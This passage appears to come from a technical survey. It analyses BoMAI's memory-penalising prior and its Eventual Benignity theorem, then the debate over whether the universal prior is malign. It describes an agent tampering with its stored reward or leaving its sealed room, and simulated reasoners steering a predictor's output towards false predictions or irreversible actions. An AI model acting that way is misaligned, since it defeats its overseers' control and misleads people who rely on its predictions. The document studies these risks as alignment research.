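| 0.5 | 1,024 to 1 for the operator model | 1,024 to 1 for the stored-reward model |
| 0.25 | about a million to 1 for the operator model | even |
| 0.1 | ten billion to 1 for the operator model | about 9,500 to 1 for the operator model |

A designer who doesn't know how large such an advantage might be has a reason to make $\beta$ very small. But the penalty applies to all memory used during an episode, including the memory needed to model the operator well. Each cell adds $\log_2(1/\beta)$ bits to the penalty, which is 1 bit when $\beta$ is 0.5 and 6.6 bits when it is 0.01. Suppose a detailed model of the operator uses 10,000 more cells than a crude one and its predictions score half a bit better per step. It overtakes the crude model after 20,000 steps when $\beta$ is 0.5 and after about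 133,000 when $\beta$ is 0.01.

### From the penalty to the theorem

A world-model is $\varepsilon$-accurate on-policy after episode $i$ if, for every event that could happen from then on under the agent's policy, the model's probability for that event is within $\varepsilon$ of the true probability. This standard of accuracy is strict because it covers the whole future. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.01, a model fails if its probability for a single event a million episodes away is off by 2 percentage points.

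The Space Requirements Assumption states that, for small enough $\varepsilon$, every non-benign model that meets this standard uses more memory during an episode than $\mu$, a perfectly accurate world-model. This has to hold with probability 1 and for every episode. The rationale is that any accurate model has to represent the room, so one that also represents outside events needs more memory.

Lemma 1 covers the other half of the argument. It concerns $\hat\nu^{(i)}$, the most probable model at the start of episode $i$, and $\text{Space}(\nu)$, the number of cells $\ell$ that a model may use during an episode:

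$$\lim_{\beta \to 0}\; \inf_\pi\; P_\mu^\pi\left[\,\exists i_0\; \forall i > i_0:\ \text{Space}(\hat\nu^{(i)}) \le \text{Space}(\mu)\,\right] = 1.$$

Whatever policy the agent follows, we can choose $\beta$ small enough that, with probability as close to 1 as we like, the most probable model never uses more memory than the true one from some episode onwards. The proof has four steps.

1. Call a model heavy if it uses more memory than $\mu$. Combine all the heavy models into a single composite that averages their predictions and has their total prior weight.
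2. Whenever a heavy model is the most probable of all, its posterior weight is at least that of $\mu$. The composite's weight is then at least that of $\mu$ too, because it includes that model.
3. Since $\mu$ is true, no rival's likelihood can easily get far ahead of it. For any number $c$, the chance that the composite's likelihood is at least $c$ times that of $\mu$ in infinitely many episodes is at most $1/c$, by an earlier result of Hutter's.
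4. A smaller $\beta$ reduces the composite's prior weight relative to $\mu$. Once $\mu$ starts with more than $c$ times the composite's weight, the composite can catch up only by gaining a factor of $c$ in likelihood. The chance that heavy models keep returning to first place forever is therefore below $1/c$.

The main result, the Eventual Benignity theorem, is that BoMAI's most probable model is benign in every episode after some point, with a probability that approaches 1 as $\beta$ approaches 0. The proof combines the assumption with the lemma.

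1. With probability 1, the most probable model is $\varepsilon$-accurate from some episode onwards.
2. By the assumption, any model that is both this accurate and non-benign uses more memory than $\mu$.
3. By the lemma, with a probability that approaches 1 as $\beta$ shrinks, the most probable model eventually never uses more memory than $\mu$.
4. After both points have passed, a non-benign model in first place would have to use more memory than $\mu$ and also no more than $\mu$. That is impossible, so the model in first place is benign.

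The most probable model may keep changing forever, as in the earlier result about agents that follow it, but every model that ranks first after that point is benign. Cohen and colleagues call an agent that plans with a benign model unambitious, because no effect its actions have outside the room could raise the rewards it is trying to maximise.

The lemma requires a very small $\beta$. Suppose the part of the prior that depends on the machine sums to 1 over all machines and gives the true model's machine a weight of $2^{-20}$. Then $\beta$ has to be about $10^{-8}$ for the proof to limit the chance of failure to 1 percent. If the weight is $2^{-1000}$, which is still generous for a description of the world, $\beta$ has to be about $10^{-303}$. Each cell then adds a penalty of about 1,007 bits, and the detailed model of the operator in the earlier example would need about 20 million steps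 to overtake the crude one. The bound may be far too cautious, since it covers every heavy model at once. But choosing a smaller $\beta$ to be more confident in the eventual result also lengthens the period in which BoMAI has a poor model of its operator.

### Whether outside simulation always takes more memory

The argument now depends on the Space Requirements Assumption. Cohen and colleagues looked for evidence for it in OpenAI Gym, a collection of simulated tasks with a public leaderboard. They tested only the general idea that modelling a larger environment takes more memory. They measured an environment's size by the number of quantities that describe its state, and memory by the width of the widest hidden layer in a program's neural network. For each task, they took the program with the narrowest network among those that scored above the median.

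| Task | Quantities in the state | Width of network |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain car (continuous) | 2 | 20 |
| Pendulum | 3 | 8 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 24 |
| Acrobot | 6 | 64 |
| Lunar lander | 8 | 64 |
| Lunar lander (continuous) | 8 | 128 |
| Walker | 11 | 64 |
| Ant | 11 | 110 |
| Bipedal walker | 24 | 400 |
| Bipedal walker (hardcore) | 24 | 1,600 |

The widths tend to rise with the size of the state, but ten programs of this kind are very little evidence for or against the assumption. The pendulum program has a larger state than the mountain car program but a network less than half as wide. Three programs have 64 units for states of 6, 8 and 11 quantities, which suggests that their programmers picked a customary number instead of looking for the smallest that would work. Several of the programs also use model-free methods such as DQN, so their networks choose actions or estimate returns instead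 of predicting percepts.

The tasks are also unrelated, whereas the assumption compares a room with the same room plus part of the world around it. Cohen and colleagues say the next step would be to compare environments where one contains the other, but they found no such data. They present the table only as a sign that experiments could bear on the assumption. Even a perfect trend would not prove the assumption, because it allows no exceptions. The lemma would not cover even one accurate, non-benign model that used no more memory than $\mu$.

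There is also some reason to expect exceptions, because the assumption compares models that are accurate about the agent's own policy with a model that is accurate about every policy. Suppose BoMAI has settled into writing research proposals about one disease. To predict its percepts, a model only has to represent how the operator responds to such proposals, while the true model also has to represent how the operator would respond to a poem, an insult or a chess problem. A rival model could omit those other responses and use the saved cells for a rough account of how someone might tamper with the memory. If that account is wrong, BoMAI will find out only when it acts on it.

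A different objection came up when Cohen first published the design online, and the discussion under the post *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019) credits it to David Krueger. To predict what the operator will type, a model has to predict what the operator is thinking, and operators think about the outside world. If BoMAI proposes a wind farm, the operator will imagine the farm, the neighbours and the electricity bills before choosing a reward. A faithful model of the room therefore contains a simulation of outside events that might follow the episode. A non-benign model could reuse that simulation to predict what will really happen, so its extra penalty might be small or zero.

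Cohen accepted that an accurate model would simulate the operator's thoughts in detail, including what the operator imagines about the future. In his view, those thoughts are events inside the room, so a benign model can contain them. He also accepted that a rival model could reuse some of the work, but he replied that the reuse would be incomplete. The operator won't imagine everything outside the room that affects later episodes, and a model that is accurate over many episodes has to calculate the rest.

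This reply is convincing for nearly perfect models. The theorem requires only that the non-benign model use slightly more memory than the true one, because a small enough $\beta$ can turn a one-cell difference into arbitrarily large odds in favour of the true model. The reply is less convincing for the rough models that a real computer would use, as Cohen partly conceded. If a model's picture of the outside world is no better than the operator's, the operator's picture may be all it needs, leaving no extra memory use to penalise.

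### Closing the places where a model can work for free

When Krueger raised his objection, the prior penalised computing time instead of memory. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, found a serious flaw in that version. It penalised a model for the time it took to run but not for the time another program took to write the model's description. That program could calculate the right percepts for every possible sequence of actions in the first $N$ episodes and store them in a table. The model would then only have to look them up, which takes little time. For any realistic number of episodes, a slow simulation of anything could avoid the penalty this way.

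Cohen changed the prior in response, and by February 2020 he had replaced it with the one based on memory. According to the notes added to *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, this also made two of the original assumptions unnecessary, and the Space Requirements Assumption took their place. A table doesn't help a model under the new prior, because the model can't move along the unbounded tape during an episode to find the right entry, and every cell a table takes up on the bounded tape counts towards the memory the prior penalises.

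The 2020 version still left one place to store information for free. A Turing machine is always in one of a finite number of internal states, and its rules can depend on which. A machine with 1,024 times as many states can remember as much as one with ten more cells, yet its $\ell$ is no larger. A non-benign model could therefore move its simulation of the outside world from the bounded tape into its table of rules. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, the journal version of the paper, close this gap by counting both kinds of memory. For a machine with $S$ states,

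$$\text{Space}(\nu) = \ell + \log_2 S,$$

so doubling the number of states costs as much as adding a cell. They also give the whole prior explicitly:

$$w(\nu) \propto \frac{1}{S^2 N_S}\,\beta^{\,\text{Space}(\nu)},$$

where $N_S$ is the number of machines with $S$ states. Dividing by $N_S$ shares out the weight among machines of the same size. With this formula they can prove that the agent starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, which the 2020 paper had only required. The earlier result that BoMAI relies on its mentor less and less depends on this.

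Both versions define a benign model the same way, but the journal version adds that a non-benign model may not correspond to anything recognisable in the world. This makes the assumption harder to defend, because the argument about extra space applies to a model that represents the room and some of its surroundings. It gives no reason why a model that represents neither should need more memory than the true one.

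The journal version also proposes two variants of BoMAI meant to produce correct answers rather than merely convincing ones. One puts two agents in the sealed room to argue opposite sides of a question before the operator, and both lose if the door opens early. The other replaces reward with a score for how well the agent's messages help the operator predict future events. After reading the messages, the operator states a probability that some event will happen, and a log of real outcomes later shows whether it did. Without the sealed room, an agent could raise its score by rigging the log. Cohen and colleagues prevent this by including only models in which the log does not depend on the agent's actions. This rules out the dangerous hypothesis from the start, whereas BoMAI's prior only makes it less probable. They can do this because they know which part of the percept is the log and can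 treat it separately.

### A guarantee about the distant future

The theorem shows that a last non-benign episode exists with high probability, but not when it occurs. Before then, BoMAI may plan with a model in which tampering increases its reward.

Christiano argued in the 2019 discussion that a guarantee of this kind doesn't need a special prior. Whenever BoMAI acts on a false belief that tampering will increase its reward, the false model and the true one predict different percepts, and the false one loses weight. This can happen only finitely many times, so after some episode BoMAI never acts on such a belief again. Like the theorem, this argument assumes that the agent and its operators survive the early episodes.

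Cohen agreed about the logic but didn't want to rely on trial and error with dangerous plans to get the result. A penalty in the prior can rank the stored-reward model second before BoMAI has ever tried to tamper with anything. He added that a mentor could control a long run of early episodes, until simple models that take reward from the computer's memory no longer ranked first. BoMAI would then be in control for a period while its predictions about its own policy were still inaccurate. Cohen thought it could be dangerous during that period only through confusion, like a self-driving car that misreads the road, and he couldn't think of a plausible example.

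Christiano was right about the theorem as stated, since BoMAI would eventually stop acting on such beliefs even without the penalty in its prior. The argument for the penalty is that it could prevent the first attempt, but neither version of the paper proves that it does.

Cohen and colleagues offer an informal reason for optimism about the early period. The mentor can demonstrate many times that BoMAI gets no more reward once the door opens, so BoMAI will soon learn this, and should do so long before it knows enough about the outside world, which it never sees directly, to make elaborate plans there. This would discourage it from planning to leave the room and collect rewards outside. But the stored-reward model also predicts a row of zeros whenever the door opens early and nobody tampers with the memory, so these demonstrations give the two models equal likelihoods, however often the mentor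 repeats them.

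## World-models that contain simulated reasoners

BoMAI's prior penalises a model for simulating the world around the sealed room. AIXI's prior has no such penalty, and its model class contains short programs that simulate entire universes, some quite unlike the agent's own. In 2016, Paul Christiano argued that intelligent beings in some of these universes could gain control of the agent's predictions. His argument concerns the universal prior, the simplicity prior Solomonoff used to predict a sequence without choosing actions. Critics call this prior malign if such beings have enough weight in it to sway important decisions.

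*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a prediction that would be worth influencing. People give a predictor a sequence of bits from a sensor and ask it to predict the next ones. A person in a sealed room will think for a year and then produce those bits, so an accurate prediction would give the result of a year's thought immediately.

### The argument step by step

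1. A short program can simulate a rich universe. In Conway's Game of Life, for example, cells on a grid live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive, yet patterns of cells can carry out any computation.
2. If such a universe runs for long enough, it may produce intelligent life that spreads and controls much of what happens there. The program contains only the physical laws and the starting state, so the inhabitants add nothing to its length.
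3. The inhabitants could discover that their physical laws are simple. They could infer that some short programs simulate their universe and read bits off a part of it, and that these programs are hypotheses in the universal prior.
4. Some inhabitants might want influence over other universes. They would simulate those universes, look for people who base important decisions on the universal prior, and work out what data those people have.
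5. They would write the same data in the parts of their own universe that a short program is most likely to read. Any program that read those parts would predict the data perfectly and keep its weight.
6. At an important moment they would write something false, and the people who relied on the prediction would act on it.

Mark Xu's restatement, *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020), gives an example from our own universe. One program in the prior simulates our universe and, from the year 2100, outputs 1 every hour if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and 0 if there isn't. We could choose that program's output by moving iron. The program is too long to have much weight, so anyone trying to influence the prior would look for a shorter one. In the Game of Life, a shorter program might read a cell near where the first live cells were.

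Xu argues that a program that predicts correctly and then goes wrong doesn't have to be longer than one that stays right, because it contains no instruction to go wrong. The false prediction follows from the simulated inhabitants' plans, which follow from the physical laws and the starting state.

### Comparing the two descriptions in bits

The rival hypothesis describes the sensor data directly. It simulates the predictor's own universe, locates the camera and converts its physical state into bits. The laws of physics don't single out one camera on one planet, so specifying its location may take many bits. The inhabitants of the other universe can find the same camera by searching through simulations. This search takes an enormous amount of computation time, but the universal prior doesn't penalize hypotheses for that.

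The following figures are invented to show how the comparison works.

| | Direct description | Programs with simulated reasoners |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and starting state | 200 bits | 200 bits |
| Where and how to read off the data | 300 bits | 50 bits |
| Only 1 such universe in 1,000 makes the attempt | – | 10 bits |
| The inhabitants pick one of $10^{15}$ important sequences at random | – | 50 bits |
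| Total | 500 bits | 310 bits |

The last two figures are probabilities expressed in bits. With these values, the programs with reasoners start with about $10^{57}$ times the weight of the direct description. Both predict the data perfectly until the inhabitants deviate, so the ratio doesn't change before then.

The limit on excess loss still holds, but it gives little protection. If the data are deterministic, it allows up to 500 wrong predictions here, and the simulated reasoners could try to cause those errors where they matter most.

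The inhabitants need few bits to pick a sequence because they consider only predictors who make important decisions and whose reference machine gives the inhabitants' universe a short description. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses such a machine, and that one decision in 1,000 is important. Concentrating on those cases saves about 30 to 40 bits. Christiano calls this advantage the anthropic update.

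Xu also estimates the length of a program with reasoners. Programmers have written the Game of Life in as few as 6 bytes, depending on the language. Xu adds 8 bytes for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and 2 for the rule that reads off the data. The total is about 16 bytes, though Xu considers anything from 10 to 1,000 plausible. The 8-byte figure has little support, because Xu's reference points are small patterns that grow forever or copy themselves, which are far simpler than intelligent life. Xu then compares the total with the million or more bytes of information in the predictor's data. But the reasoners have to reproduce those data too, and only the difference in length between the two descriptions affects the odds.

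### Whether the inhabitants could steer the output

Cohen replied that the inhabitants wouldn't know where to write. The machine in his version of the prior has work tapes, on which the universe develops, and a separate output tape. Nothing on the output tape affects the work tapes, so the inhabitants never see evidence of what it contains. The rules for output are also independent of the rules for the universe. For every machine that outputs 1 in some circumstance, an equally probable machine outputs 0.

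According to Cohen, the inhabitants could infer that if someone is running their program to make predictions and would stop after a wrong one, its output must have matched the data so far. The best way to keep it matching is to carry on as before. They also shouldn't expect the program to take its output from a conspicuously simple part of their world, because a much simpler program could produce whatever happens there. The output probably depends on the most complicated parts of their society, and changing those to send a message would be costly and unpopular.

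Christiano answered that he had in mind a predictor that reasons about the universal prior without anyone needing to run the programs, so a false prediction would not end anyone's simulation. The inhabitants also don't need to know how a program reads data from their universe. They can guess, and write the same message in many places, such as near the first live cells, in the most energetic events they can produce, or in front of a vast number of cameras. Most of these guesses will be wrong, but the direct description also needs a rule for reading off data, and the builders of an ordinary camera did nothing to make that rule short.

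They disagreed most sharply about the symmetry between 0 and 1. Cohen thought it meant that no action could make a 1 more likely than a 0 as the next bit. Suppose the predictor's data so far are 0110 and the inhabitants want it to predict a 1. They write 01101. A program that reads their message correctly outputs 01101, and one that swaps the symbols outputs 10010. The second program gets the first bit wrong, so it has no weight by the time the predictor reaches the fifth. Every program that reads the message and still has weight predicts a 1.

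Christiano is right here, because the inhabitants are trying to influence only predictors that have already seen particular data. Cohen later accepted that writing a long string somewhere makes it slightly more likely to appear in the output, but he still thought the inhabitants' control would be very imprecise. He then gave a numerical estimate for each step.

| Step | Cohen's estimate |
|---|---|
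| Intelligent life appears | 18 bits |
| The program hasn't yet produced any output | 18 bits |
| The inhabitants guess correctly how it will read their universe | 40 bits |
| They decide to imitate data that matter to other people's decisions | 15 bits |
| They deviate at an important moment | 5 bits |

The total is 96 bits, but Cohen later lowered his estimate for the correct guess to 25 bits, which reduces the total to 81. He compared this with a program that applies the anthropic update directly, by searching simulated universes for data that people use in important decisions and outputting those data. This program has no inhabitants who could betray anyone. Cohen estimated its length at 30 bits, so even with the lower total, it would have about $2^{51}$ times the weight of the programs with reasoners.

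Christiano thought a similar program could search for signals that civilisations had built for it to find. Such a signal should be easier to describe than "data that someone uses for an important decision". Cohen's first impression was that the two descriptions would differ by only 8 to 15 bits. Christiano was also surprised that Cohen's last two estimates implied that only about one civilisation in a million would make the attempt.

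The disagreement is therefore about the lengths of programs that nobody has written, and each estimate could easily be wrong by more than the difference between the totals. Christiano's own main doubt was whether the inhabitants would have a motive to write the message, because doing so benefits them only if the predictor's beliefs depend on what they do.

### Whether the inhabitants could out-compute the predictor

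The blogger nostalgebraist raised a different doubt in 2024. The universal prior is uncomputable, while every inhabitant of a simulated universe is part of a computation. On this view, the inhabitants can influence the prior but can't reason about it, because they can't calculate it or simulate anyone who uses it exactly. They could simulate people who use a computable approximation, but people who needed answers in a reasonable time would choose one that favours fast programs. A program that simulates a universe until life evolves there is extremely slow, so it would have almost no weight in that approximation, and the inhabitants couldn't influence predictions made with it.

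The inhabitants may also be unable to simulate the predictor quickly enough. If the predictor runs the inhabitants' program, a full simulation of the predictor contains a slower copy of the inhabitants. The predictor may therefore make the prediction they want to change long before their simulation reaches it.

One reply is that influence doesn't require a full simulation. One of ten experts advising a government can guess how officials will choose among the experts and shape their advice accordingly, without simulating the whole government. nostalgebraist accepts that partial understanding might be enough, but points out that people who present the argument usually assume this without showing it. The objection seems to rule out the strongest version of the argument, in which the inhabitants look up exactly who uses the universal prior and what those people will do. It leaves a weaker version,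 in which they reason about a predictor that is less efficient than they are. If a predictor already made the best possible use of its computing time, no reasoner inside one of its hypotheses could predict better with the same amount of computing time.

### A problem with simulation in general

David Matolcsi's 2024 essay *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* makes the argument without relying on the Solomonoff prior. In his story, people have built an honest oracle, a machine that predicts the results of decisions. They ask it how likely their president is to approve of the outcome in ten years if they fight an alien civilisation, and if they accept its demands instead. War would turn out better by ordinary reckoning. But the oracle reasons that other civilisations could use few resources to simulate an oracle at this moment many times, in order to influence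 real ones. It concludes that it is probably in such a simulation, and that the simulators probably favour the aliens. They would show it an approving president only if it recommended surrender, so it recommends surrender.

Matolcsi thinks the problem lies mainly in the question, which asked for a probability. A decision in the real universe may affect a whole civilisation's future, while the same decision in a brief simulation affects very little. Suppose the oracle assigns probability 0.999 to being in a simulation where surrender always wins approval and war never does. In the real universe, war wins approval with probability 0.9 and surrender with probability 0.1. The oracle then reports a probability of approval of 0.9991 for surrender and 0.0009 for war. If a good outcome is worth 1 in the simulation and a million in the real universe, the expected values are about 101 for surrender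 and 900 for war, so war becomes the better choice.

When there are infinitely many simulations, the oracle needs a way to weight them, and the universal prior does so by the length of their descriptions. Xu attributes the problem partly to the prior's strange notion of simplicity, whereas Matolcsi thinks the prior mostly causes confusion. Matolcsi also doubts that the problem will matter in practice any time soon.

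A review published beneath Xu's essay also argues that the problem is not specific to the universal prior, but gives a different cause. It lists three conditions: the agent prefers simple explanations, it can reason about which civilisations might simulate it, and its hypotheses refer directly to its own actions and observations. The last condition holds for every world-model in this theory, because the theory places the agent outside its environment. Such a hypothesis has to explain why the data come from this agent's sensors and not from a random cloud of dust. If simulators focus on the agent, a simulation explains this with little added complexity.

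This consideration partly changed Cole Wyeth's mind. In *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025), he says he used to trust the universal prior to weigh evidence properly. If it gave serious weight to the possibility of a simulation, people should too, so it was hardly an attack. He now thinks the prior makes a mistake that people don't make. People know that anything predicting their universe is part of it, probably a brain or a computer. Solomonoff's predictor doesn't start with this information, so it needs extra bits to specify it. A hypothesis in which a universe's inhabitants simulate only decision-makers needs fewer extra bits, because it already implies part of that information.

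Wei Dai, whose reply Wyeth quotes, writes the comparison as a sum. Let $P$ be the laws of physics, which the two universes share. The real world costs

$$K(P) + K(\text{start} \mid P) + K(\text{location of the real planet} \mid \dots),$$

and a simulated copy costs

$$K(P) + K(\text{start}' \mid P) + K(\text{location of the copy} \mid \dots),$$

where $\text{start}'$ is the starting state of the simulators' universe. If the two totals are about equal and the simulators run a trillion copies, the copies together greatly outweigh the original. However, naming one particular copy out of a trillion takes about 40 bits, which cancels the advantage of having a trillion of them. What counts is how easily a short rule lands on any of the copies. That depends on how prominent they are in the simulators' universe, not simply on how many there are.

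Wyeth says the simulators' universe would have to be simple and produce intelligent life fairly soon, because a very late moment can take many bits to specify. Its inhabitants would have to care a great deal about other universes and have vast computing power, and they may have to coordinate with rival simulators. He also expects the effect to fade, possibly over many years, because moments with short descriptions become rarer as time passes, and an agent that gets through many of them without interference learns that it isn't in that kind of simulation. He concludes that the argument has no obvious logical flaw but that the universal prior probably isn't malign in practice.

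That seems a fair reading of the evidence. The remaining disagreement is about which repair would help. Matolcsi would change what people ask the predictor, while the review and Wyeth's diagnosis both point to hypotheses that leave out the predictor's place in the world.

### When the agent predicts reward and chooses actions

In Christiano's original setting, a program that predicts the next bit wrongly loses weight as soon as the true bit arrives, but when an agent chooses actions, a program loses no weight for a false prediction about the result of an action the agent doesn't take.

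Suppose button A gives a reward of 0.4 per step and button C gives 0.3. The agent has always pressed A, but the inhabitants of a simulated universe want it to press C. Their program, which has a weight of 0.9, starts predicting that one more press of A will end all reward, while still predicting C correctly. The direct description has the other 0.1. Pressing A is now worth 0.04 in the mixture and pressing C is worth 0.3, so the agent presses C and receives 0.3. Both models predicted this reward, so, as with the dogmatic prior, the weights don't change and the agent can keep pressing C forever.

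The agent would more easily detect a prediction that was too high. If the program predicted a reward of 1 for C, the agent would press C, receive 0.3 and give the program less weight. This correction would come too late if pressing C had done something irreversible, such as giving another system control of the agent's computer.

A reward-maximiser also can't use Matolcsi's remedy, which is to give less importance to what happens in a small simulation. To AIXI, a reward of 1 counts the same whoever delivers it. "Simulators will reward this action" is another account of where reward comes from, and it can fit the past as well as the accounts based on the box and the camera. The agent has no reason to care whether it is in the real world or a simulation, though its designers would care very much.

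The inhabitants' task is harder in one respect when the agent chooses actions, because the correct percept then depends on what the agent does. Their program could write each action somewhere in their universe, or they could prepare a percept for every possible action and let the program pick the matching one. Either way takes extra bits, although the direct description also has to specify where the agent's actions enter the world. If the program wrote the actions into their universe, the inhabitants might notice a place that didn't obey their physical laws. That would be evidence that someone was using their universe as a model. Cohen assumed they could get hardly any such evidence, and it still wouldn't show them which part of their universe the program reads.

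### Limits on time and memory

The speed prior's penalty for running time grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. A program that takes $10^{60}$ steps has about 199 bits added to its length, and one that takes $10^{12}$ steps has about 40 added. In the invented example, the programs with reasoners would go from 310 bits to 509 if they took $10^{60}$ steps. A model that took $10^{12}$ steps would need a description of at most 469 bits to match them. The direct description gets a similar penalty if it also simulates a universe.

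Xu thinks the speed prior might reduce the reasoners' influence, but allows that there could be a universe where intelligent life appears quickly. Xu also reports an argument by Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, that a fast program can contain something slower and less safe. For example, a program might search for a neural network and then use it to make predictions. A very fast network could take longer to find, so the fastest program overall may use a network that runs longer than necessary, and that network could use the extra time to pursue its own aims.

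A strict limit on running time goes further, since it can exclude any program that simulates a universe, including those that contain the civilisations in Christiano's story. In a discussion beneath Wyeth's essay, one commenter proposes a predictor that considers only programs up to a fixed length and running time, for which a version of the limit on excess loss still holds. Another replies that these programs may still include a compact reasoner with goals that is better at induction than the predictor itself. The limit on loss wouldn't exclude such a reasoner, which could predict well almost all the time and save its errors for important moments.

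The memory-penalising prior from the last section has a similar gap. It penalises only memory used during an episode, so a simulated civilisation could think for as long as it liked between episodes. It could then write a compact set of predictions on the bounded tape, accurate for the actions BoMAI usually takes and false for the others. If those predictions took up no more cells than the true model uses, the penalty would not put the false world-model at a disadvantage. The Space Requirements Assumption has to rule out cases like this.

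Xu discusses one measure that targets the anthropic update instead of the reasoners. The designers could use precise historical data to choose the reference machine. Simulators would then have to reproduce that history in detail to learn which prior the predictor uses; otherwise they couldn't concentrate on predictors that favour their universe. The measure fails if some civilisation has enough computing power to reproduce the history, or if civilisations in different universes can coordinate.
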